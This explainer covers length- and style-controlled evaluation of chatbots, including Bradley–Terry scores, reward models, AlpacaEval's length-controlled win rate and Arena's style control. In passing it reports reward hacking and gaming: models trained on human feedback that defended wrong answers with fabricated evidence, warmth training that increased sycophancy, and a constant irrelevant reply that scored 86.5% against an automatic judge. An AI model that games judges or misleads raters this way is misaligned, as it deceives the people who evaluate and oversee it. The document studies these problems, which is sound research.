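# Length- and style-controlled evaluation and debiased reward models

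## What surface cues do to ratings, and what a correction estimates

Length- and style-controlled evaluation is a group of statistical techniques for rating AI chatbots more fairly. Developers often rate a chatbot by showing a person or another AI model two answers to the same question and recording which one wins. Longer, better formatted or more cheerful answers tend to win, sometimes even when they are wrong. The techniques try to remove that advantage from the ratings. Some apply regression after the votes are collected, and others change how models learn from the votes.

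A *surface cue* is a feature of how an answer is presented, such as length, bold text, lists, emoji or tone, that can sway a rating whether or not the answer is right. *Correctness* means that an answer is right according to a reference answer, a proof, a test or an expert audit, independent of the rater's opinion. For most purposes, a correction should make ratings follow correctness more closely. Whether it does has to be tested, because the result depends on how surface cues correlate with correctness in the data.

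### From votes to scores

Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether 91 is prime. One replies, "No, 91 is 7 times 13." The other writes three friendly paragraphs with a bold heading and a list of facts about primes, and incorrectly concludes that 91 is prime. The rater picks the longer reply. A record of one prompt, two answers and the rater's choice is called a *pairwise preference*.

A *win rate* condenses many such choices between one model and a fixed baseline model. If a judge prefers the model's answer on 40 prompts out of 100, its win rate is 40%. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe and then correct, uses 805 prompts. Its judge returns a probability instead of a flat verdict, and the benchmark averages those probabilities:

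$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the model and the baseline, and $f$ is the judge's probability of preferring $z_m$. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to choose between answers or score them in place of a person. If the judge gave the long reply about 91 a probability of 0.7, that prompt would count as 0.7 of a win.

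Public leaderboards have no single baseline, because voters see whichever two models the site happens to pair. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such a tangle of votes into one strength score $\beta$ per model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) into a probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 1 to 73%, and 2 to 88%, so a model one unit stronger than its rival should win 73% of their meetings. Logistic regression estimates the strengths, with the names of the two contestants as its only inputs. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of the French government's chatbot arena Compar:IA, converts the strengths to a chess-style scale, $1000 + 400\,\beta/\ln(10)$. On this scale, a gap of 400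 points means tenfold odds, and a gap of one unit in $\beta$ is about 174 points.

A *reward model* applies the same formula to single answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number $r$, and training adjusts the network until the differences in score fit the recorded choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)$$

If a reward model gives 1.2 to the short reply about 91 and 2.2 to the long one, it predicts that a rater will choose the long one 73% of the time. Developers use these scores to train a chatbot or to select among its answers, so training pushes the chatbot towards whatever raters rewarded. Longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), and reward models learn to use length as a proxy for quality.

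None of these formulas has a term for whether 91 is prime. Correctness enters the scores only as far as it moves the rater.

### How cues and correctness come apart

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to check 900 chatbot outputs for ten kinds of error, and a separate group to rate the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing to answer lowered an output's score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt had said lowered it by much less.

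A second experiment varied tone. The researchers put a hidden instruction before each prompt telling the model to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, with instructions to look claims up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rate.

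| Hidden instruction | Factual error rate, crowdworkers | Factual error rate, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, and crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in them. The auditors were the paper's own authors, who concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. If they applied a stricter standard, that could explain a constant gap between their error rates and the crowdworkers', but not easily one that grows from 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. Some of the real difference in error rates arose because cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues could not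 tell which influenced the other, since good answers may simply seem more assertive.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tests length with a cleaner design, varying the explanation while keeping the answer the same. Its 301 participants read a language model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question and estimated the probability that it was right. For 179 of them, the explanations came in three lengths. Depending on the model, the median was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The third version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (a Bayes factor of 25, where above 10 is strong evidence), and more confident with short explanations than with the nine-word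 version (a Bayes factor above 100).

Participants' extra confidence did not come with a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this ability as the probability that a randomly drawn right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly drawn wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, which is not good evidence of a real difference. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were right that the long explanations did not convey.

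These participants judged one answer at a time and mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, so applying the result to pairwise votes requires an inference. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the model's default explanations. This matters for any correction because a cue in the wording can carry information about correctness if someone links the two.

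Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone while preserving their meaning and accuracy, then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites. They tested the models on questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exams. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

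Length does not account for this. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters against 877), and adjusting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points. Retraining alone does not explain it either, since three of the models did about as well as the originals or better when trained on the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. The warm models' scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics held up, apart from one drop in the smallest model, so a developer who looked only at those tests would mostly have missed the problem. The study does not measure how raters vote on the warm answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation among others, that raters reward warmth over correctness and that models learn this preference from them.

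### The direct effect

A response's tone can correlate with its errors, and its length may or may not correlate with its thoroughness, so it matters exactly what "controlling for length" computes.

A model's identity affects the rater's vote in more than one way. The rater responds to whether the model's answers are correct and relevant, and also to how long they are. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, an intermediate step between a cause and its effect. They use a regression to estimate the *direct effect*, which is how far the model's identity would shift the vote if the two answers had the same length. For the question about 91, this means estimating which reply the rater would choose if both were one sentence long, or both three paragraphs.

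The direct effect includes every influence on ratings except the one held fixed, which is one reason it does not measure correctness. With length equalised, bold headings and a confident tone still count in the model's favour. The regression can include these cues too, as in style control, but only those that someone has thought of and can measure.

Correctness may itself make answers longer. A reply that covers the exception on which a legal question turns has more words than one that leaves it out. Holding length fixed then removes part of the effect of being right. Zilinskas and colleagues note that adjusting for presentation removes a bias if presentation sways users independently of content, but removes signal if stronger models produce clearer and fuller answers. Ordinary votes fit both possibilities. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that telling them apart takes an experiment that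 varies presentation while the content stays the same.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) has a dataset in which length and quality overlap almost completely. The output that was better by construction was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, while human raters chose the better one in 66.9%. Always choosing the longer output would have beaten the human raters by 32 percentage points. With that much overlap, no regression on the votes can determine whether a rater who picked the longer answer preferred its length or its substance.

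*Judging the Judges* (2026) avoids the overlap, for LLM judges, by constructing two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the longer answer is the shorter one plus filler, and in the second, the shorter answer is a truncated version of a complete one. A judge that favors length alone should pick the longer answer in both kinds, while a judge that tracks quality should pick it only in the second. Of the five judges tested, Claude came closest to tracking quality, picking the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time and leaning slightly against the filler.

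*One Bias After Another* (2026) states a sensible, modest target for correcting reward models. Scores need not be neutral about length in general, but length should make no difference among equally correct answers, so that wordiness alone never raises a wrong answer above a right one. Meeting this target requires knowing which answers are right, information the usual regressions lack.

### When removal helps and when it harms

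Some arithmetic makes the stakes clearer. Take pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, and one is longer than the other. Suppose the rater's log-odds of picking an answer are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = 1 \cdot R + 1 \cdot L$$

where $R$ is $+1$ if the answer is the right one and $-1$ if it is the wrong one, and $L$ is $+1$ if it is the longer and $-1$ if it is the shorter. When the right answer is also the longer, its log-odds are 2 and the rater picks it 88% of the time. When it is the shorter, the terms cancel and the rater picks it 50% of the time. Removing the length term leaves log-odds of 1, hence 73%, in every pair.

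| Rater | Right answer is the longer one in | Raw votes agree with the truth | After removing the length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs correctness and length equally | 50% of pairs | 69% | 73% |
| Weighs correctness and length equally | 80% of pairs | 80% | 73% |
| Cannot tell right from wrong, likes length | 50% of pairs | 50% | 50% |
| Cannot tell right from wrong, likes length | 80% of pairs | 64% | 50% |

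The first two rows show the same rater with the same bias. Removal raises that rater's agreement by four points in one dataset and lowers it by seven in the other, and the datasets differ only in how often the right answer is the longer one. With these weights, removal breaks even when the right answer is longer in about 61% of pairs. The case for removal is stronger if the cue goes with errors, as warmth did in the models of Ibrahim and colleagues. When the right answer carries the cue in only 30% of pairs, raw agreement is 61%, and removal raises it by 12 points, to the same 73%.

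The last two rows are the discouraging ones, because a correction cannot add knowledge that the rater never had. Where ratings were related to the truth only through length, removing the effect of length also removes that relationship.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) finds that judges of image-based questions behave much like that rater. The cue here is how informative an answer looks, which usually goes with length. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges reached accuracies above 65%. On data rebalanced so that it was the wrong choice in half the pairs, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would have scored about 68% on the original data and 50% on the rebalanced data, so the cue may account for most of the judges' original accuracy.

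The table also overstates how well the correction works, because it assumes that the true weight on length is known. In practice, the weight has to be estimated from votes, usually without data on which answers are right. If right answers tend to be longer, the estimated weight on length will include part of the effect of correctness. In the case where the right answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a regression on length alone would give a weight of about 1.4 instead of 1. Subtracting 1.4 from the longer answer's log-odds lowers agreement with the truth to 67%, compared with 73% when the true weight is subtracted and 80% for the raw votes. Adding the models' identities to the regression helps account for the average difference in correctness between models, but not for changes in a model's correctness from one prompt to the next.

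### Three yardsticks

Researchers have judged corrections by three measures, and the first two are much cheaper to collect than the third.

*Gameability* is how much a model's score changes when the model is told to write more or less. Dubois and colleagues measure it by scoring the same model again with an added instruction to answer "with as much detail as possible", or to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. A large change is a bad sign, because the instruction doesn't make the model more capable. But a small change is easy to get, since a score that gave every answer 50% would not change at all, and neither would the corrected votes of the rater who cannot tell right from wrong. Some change may also be justified if the concise answer leaves out something the question needed.

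*Agreement with human votes* is how closely a corrected ranking matches one built from people's choices, usually those on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. A constant score cannot match a ranking, so this measure rules out the empty score. But people can miss errors, and they marked factual errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers when an audit found them in 24.6%. Wu and Aji's experiment with deliberately flawed answers also suggests that human judgments are an imperfect guide to accuracy. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may attend more to surface features than to factuality. If voters and an LLM judge both prefer longer answers, removing the judge's preference entirely could make its ratings more accurate but lower their agreement with the votes. Higher approval also doesn't show that answers have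 improved. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing fabricated or cherry-picked evidence, which raised approval but barely changed correctness.

Measuring *agreement with correctness* requires answers that someone has checked. The most direct measure is how often the right answer in a pair is rated above the wrong one, before and after the correction, as in the worked example. This is rarely possible on leaderboards, because nobody has checked the answers that people voted on. The usual substitute is to compare the ranking of models with their ranking on a *capability benchmark*, a test scored against known answers or working code, with no preference votes. This comparison is coarser because the benchmark's questions are seldom the ones the voters asked, and because a ranking can put the models in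 a sensible order even when many of the individual votes behind it went to the wrong answer.

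## Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Its designers randomised the order of the two answers shown to the judge, but they did not control for length, because people in their data showed a similar preference for longer answers. This became a problem when AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard, because developers could then exploit the judge's preferences in ways that, according to Dubois and colleagues, would probably not have worked on people.

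The benchmark's 805 instructions come from five earlier collections. The largest, Self-Instruct, contributes 252 requests for things like emails, code and tables. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers, which average about 364 words, and judges every comparison. A raw win rate lies between 0% and 100%. It is 50% when the baseline is compared with itself, and swapping the two models changes it to 100% minus its original value. Dubois and colleagues wanted a correction that kept these properties.

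### The regression

They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$q(y=1) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $y=1$ means the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model.

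The model term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the same for all 805 instructions. It is the part of the judge's preference that depends on the model's identity, regardless of answer length.

The length term divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by $s$, the standard deviation of such differences, then applies $\tanh$ to flatten large values. The term is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three, so padding an already long answer barely changes the term. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge's preference was associated with length for this model.

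In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how much the model's chances depend on that difficulty. For example, the baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks. The term accounts for variation in the verdicts that would otherwise make the estimates of the other terms less precise, so it isn't a bias to remove.

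To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the two lengths equal. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the length term disappears, and they average what remains over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.9 and, for now, an instruction term of zero. Its answers run one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The log-odds of a win are −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.29, which gives a raw win rate of 57%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the win rate is 40%.

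The instruction term changes this only a little. If it is +0.5 on one prompt and −0.5 on another, the controlled probabilities are 52% and 29%, which average 41%.

Swapping the two models changes the model term to +0.4 and the length term to −0.69, because the other model's answers are one standard deviation shorter. The log-odds are then −0.29, which gives a win rate of 43%, or 100% minus 57%. The controlled win rate becomes 60%, or 100% minus 40%. Each pair of rates sums to 100% because swapping reverses the sign of every term, and $\sigma(-t) = 1-\sigma(t)$. This also means that the fitted terms can predict the result between two models that were never compared directly. A model with a term of −0.4 should beat one with a term of −1.0 in about 65% of comparisons, again ignoring the instruction term.

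Fitting starts with a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard (more than 120), which estimates the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at one. A separate regression for each model then estimates its $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ with those difficulties held fixed, so adding a new model doesn't change existing scores. The adjustment is applied after judging. Unlike a prompt that tells the judge to ignore length, it doesn't change individual verdicts.

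Because each model's length coefficient is fitted separately, the estimate depends on variation among that model's own answers. If nearly all of them are much longer than the baseline's, the data contain few comparisons at equal length, and the controlled win rate is an extrapolation. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which studies whether researchers can control how empathetic a model's replies are by editing its internal activity, reports the same problem. The edit almost always shortened the replies, so adjusting to zero change in length inflated the standard error, and the remaining drop in the score was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

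### Effects on scores and ranks

Dubois and colleagues ran their gameability test on six models. The table gives each model's win rates with the concise and verbose instructions, and the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Raw, concise to verbose | Difference | Length-controlled, concise to verbose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
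| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% to 22.0% | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 0.9 | 4.5% to 6.8% | 2.3 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the range shrinks from 41 points to 10. Across the models, the standard deviation of the scores relative to their size falls from 25% to 10%. The absolute ranges are less impressive for the other models, except Mixtral. GPT-4's range falls only from 13.8 points to 12.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's grows from 5.4 to 6.2, but its controlled scores are about twice as high, so the range is smaller relative to the scores. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raises its score from 25.3% to 30.3%, about the same as GPT-4's 30.2% without any extra instruction.

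The correction also reordered the leaderboard of March 2024. GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Proprietary models generally gained. The models that fell furthest were open models trained on human preferences. Three of them, whose answers averaged 2,195 to 2,616 characters, dropped eight places each. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the hypothesis that developers of open models had been exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias, perhaps unintentionally, since the benchmark was an obvious target to optimise.

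### The correlation with Chatbot Arena

The most cited result compares AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena. Length control raised the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models that appeared on both. This corresponds to a drop in the typical (root-mean-square) difference in rank from about 3.8 places to about 2.2. The improvement is sizeable, but a bootstrap, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave p = 0.07, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

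Removing a preference for length brought the ranking closer to people's votes, even though nobody had adjusted those votes for length. LMSYS, the group behind the Arena, introduced its related regression on human votes only in August 2024, in *Does style matter?*, which found that style strongly affected the rankings. The most likely explanation is that AlpacaEval overrated long-winded models by more than Arena voters did, partly because developers had tuned their models to it. Reducing its excessive preference for length could therefore improve its agreement with voters, whose preference was milder.

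The 0.98 correlation therefore shows closer agreement with the preferences of Arena voters, including any preference they had for longer responses. It does not measure correctness. It also shows little about models of similar strength, because the leaderboard ran from models with win rates of about 2% to the baseline at 50%, and models that differ so much are easier to rank.

### Truncated answers and simpler corrections

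Correcting for answer length can let a model raise its score by truncating its weaker answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this by keeping the few GPT-4 answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting all the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, since most of the answers were now useless. But a regression without a safeguard against this predicted a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. The model won when its answers were as long as the baseline's and lost when they were short, so the regression attributed the losses to shortness.

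The defence is regularisation, a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient. The fit then attributes poor performance to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This reduced the truncated answers' win rate to 12.2% and had an imperceptible effect on scores that weren't gamed, but truncation still more than triples the score. Length and quality overlap almost completely in these data, as they did in *JudgmentBench*, so the verdicts can't separate their effects, and the penalty divides them only by assumption.

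Two simpler corrections already existed. A *length-balanced* win rate splits the instructions into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, then gives the two groups equal weight. A *length-normalised* win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several such functions and kept the one that performed best, a logistic curve with an adjustable slope.

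| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Gain from truncation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Length balancing is very vulnerable to truncation because a few answers can count for half the score. If 20 of the 805 answers were longer than the baseline's and 90% of those 20 won, the length-balanced win rate would be 45% even if every other answer lost. Length normalisation does surprisingly well and resists truncation better than the regression, but it does not preserve the symmetry under swapping. Dubois and colleagues chose the regression because it preserves that symmetry, can be interpreted as a direct effect and does slightly better on the other two measures.

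These figures don't cover attacks on the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) achieved an 86.5% length-controlled win rate by giving the same irrelevant reply to every instruction.

### Matching lengths instead

Another option is to give the judge answers of similar length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose a benchmark for this, AdapAlpaca, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer all 805 instructions five times, once each in 0–200 words, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference answer from the same length range. The win rate is then calculated from the judge's actual verdicts on roughly matched pairs, without predicting its verdicts on pairs it wasn't given.

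The argument for matching depends on a theory of what length contributes to an answer's quality as the judge perceives it. Hu and colleagues split this quality into *desirability* and *information mass*. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how much is new in a text given the instruction. Quality increases with the sum of the two.

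The first test varied desirability while keeping information mass about the same. Pasting an answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below the original's 50%. Answers prompted to be biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic also did much worse than the original, while answers prompted to be logical did better. The second test varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat the originals, which beat concise ones. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for length is thus at least partly a preference for more information, since repeating the same words didn't raise the win rate.

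The split between desirability and information doesn't isolate correctness. Desirability combines it with tone and consistency, and the experiments measure all three together through GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. A judge that misses a factual error would count the answer as desirable and its false details as information.

The five sets of answers also provide a good check on the length-controlled win rate, because they all come from the same model. Hu and colleagues compared each set with AlpacaEval's original baseline answers:

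| Target range in words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Over the first four sets, the regression shrinks the range of win rates from 50 points to about 10, roughly what Dubois and colleagues found with their verbosity prompts. The last set's raw win rate is only 4 points below the previous set's, but its controlled win rate is 18 points lower. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which could explain the 4-point drop but hardly the 18-point one. Extrapolation is a more plausible cause, since answers of about 900 words are rarely compared with baseline answers of the same length.

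Twenty-five technology industry workers who know language models well also judged the same comparisons, with five of them rating each portion of the data. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers under three prompts: one for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and a "quality enhancement" prompt for detailed, relevant and logical ones.

| Prompt | People, original pairs | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, length-matched pairs | Judge, length-matched pairs |
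|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate does not match human preference, because it differs from people's votes on the original pairs by 7 to 24 points. But those votes include people's own preference for length, which the correction is meant to remove, and these people disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did. It is fairer to compare with people's votes on the length-matched pairs, from which the length-controlled win rate differs by 2 to 10 points and AdapAlpaca by about one. Matching therefore agrees more closely with people on this test, though the judge and the people could agree on overall percentages while choosing different winners on many prompts.

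Matching answers to references by length has two weaknesses. The length ranges are wide, so a 20-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference. The method also assumes that GPT-4 Turbo writes equally good references when it has to hit a given length, and the decline in the 800–1,000 set makes that doubtful for long answers. Weaker references would raise the win rates of the models compared with them.

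Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to test how much of the benefit of direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from longer answers. DPO trains a model directly on pairwise preferences, and it lengthened the answers of the three TÜLU 2 models by about 80 words. Most of the gain in win rate remained when answer lengths were matched. The smallest model gained 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 on AdapAlpaca, and the largest gained 8.3 and 7.0.

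### Whether the same answer can be shorter

The length-controlled win rate is based on the assumption that an answer's length can change while everything else about it stays the same. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that, in practice, changing an answer's length also changes other things about it.

One study surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and collected 12 adjectives that developers often put in prompts, such as "concise", "expert", "helpful" and "friendly". Three models (GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B) answered messages from everyday and task-oriented conversations, with one adjective in the prompt or with none. A judge, Qwen3-8B, compared each styled answer with the neutral one on all 12 qualities. Answers written to be concise beat the neutral ones on expertise in 25.6% of comparisons and on helpfulness in 23.2%, where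 50% would mean no effect.

Shorter answers may leave out explanations and qualifications that made the neutral ones more expert. In that case, setting the length term to zero credits a terse model with expertise that its answers didn't display. Alternatively, Qwen3-8B may rate answers as more expert because they are longer, which is the bias that the regression tries to remove. Cho and colleagues measured perceived expertise rather than correctness and did not compare answers of equal length, so their data fit both explanations.

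The effect does not seem to depend only on which answer is shorter. Prompts for "efficient" answers also made them shorter than the neutral ones in most cases, at about the same rate as prompts for "concise" ones, but the win rate on expertise was 37.8%. (The concise answers may have been shorter by more words.)

When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its answers won on expertise 70.9% of the time, but their win rate on conciseness fell from 81.2% to 48.2%. Asking for "expert" alone gave almost exactly the same results. The length-controlled win rate assigns a model a counterfactual score for answers that show roughly the same expertise in fewer words. Llama 3 did not produce such answers on request, though a stronger model might.

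### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

The AlpacaEval leaderboard appears to have stopped growing. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page, dates the last official file to December 27, 2024, and notes that it contains no frontier models from 2026. The length-controlled win rate is still used, mainly in research papers on preference training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports it on the grounds that it correlates best with Chatbot Arena, and *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, calls it the most important metric.

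Methods can rank differently on raw and length-controlled win rates. In *PIKA*, a model trained on the paper's easiest subset of data had a lower raw win rate than one trained on the older Magpie-Pro dataset (15.0% against 16.9%), but a higher length-controlled one (21.9% against 15.4%). In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most training methods raised the raw win rate, but many lowered the length-controlled one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) attributes one model's disappointing score to the length correction, because preferences from GPT-4o had probably taught the model to write answers about 200 characters longer on average. Without a check on correctness, it is hard to tell whether the extra text was padding.

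Some papers also interpret the gap between the raw and controlled win rates. *AdaDPO* (2026), for example, treats a controlled win rate well above the raw one as evidence that a model exploits length less. But the gap comes from the length term. If the judge prefers long answers, any model whose answers are mostly shorter than the baseline's will have a higher controlled win rate, as even Alpaca 7B does in the table of verbosity prompts. The paper's direct comparisons with standard DPO are better evidence. Models trained with its method had a higher controlled win rate in 13 of 16 configurations and wrote shorter answers in 12.

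With newer models, correcting for length doesn't always settle which model ranks higher. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran AlpacaEval's instructions with ten models and three judges, then checked several rankings by keeping only answers within 25% of the baseline's length and, separately, by fitting a logistic adjustment for each model. Before length was controlled for, all three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. Afterward, the order depended on the judge and the method. The smaller Qwen3-Next-80B gave longer answers than Qwen3-235B, but it beat Qwen3-235B with every judge even after length was controlled for by either method, so length does not explain that result. Ayyagari measured the judges' consistency and makes no claim about their correctness.

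The 2023 baseline is also dated. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lightest of the Gemini models Ayyagari tested, won about 85% of comparisons after the logistic adjustment, which leaves stronger models little room to score higher. Readers also need to check which win rate a new result reports, because some tools don't support the length-controlled version. According to EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, the documentation of one evaluation toolkit, the toolkit still offers the benchmark with its original judge and baseline but without length control. The benchmark's maintainers caution on their own project page, tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, that automatic judges may favour style over factuality.

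*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies AlpacaEval's regression to translations and finds that length-controlled and raw win rates agree within one or two points. This is unsurprising because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates the effect of length by asking two models to interpret the same medical reports concisely, normally or in detail. This shows how scores change with the requested length for the same model and case. The adjustment lowers the scores of long answers and raises those of short ones, but an answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero however short it is.

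## Style control in chatbot leaderboards

AlpacaEval corrects a single judge's verdicts on comparisons with a single baseline. Chatbot Arena instead collects votes from visitors, who write their own prompts and learn the models' names only after voting. The site, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression, partly because extra features are easy to add, according to its *FAQ*.

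*Style control* adds such features. LMSYS introduced it in August 2024 to explain why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience with it suggested.

### How the regression works

Style control adds four differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. One is length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The others are the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in the answer's Markdown, the markup that chat sites display as formatted text. For a vote between models A and B,

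$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{a_k - b_k}{a_k + b_k}\right)$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two answers' values for feature $k$, such as their token counts, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly votes are associated with that feature. Every $\beta$ and $\gamma$ is fitted jointly to minimise binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the formula gives a lower probability to the answer the voter chose. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\beta$ alone, which is equivalent to setting every style difference to zero.

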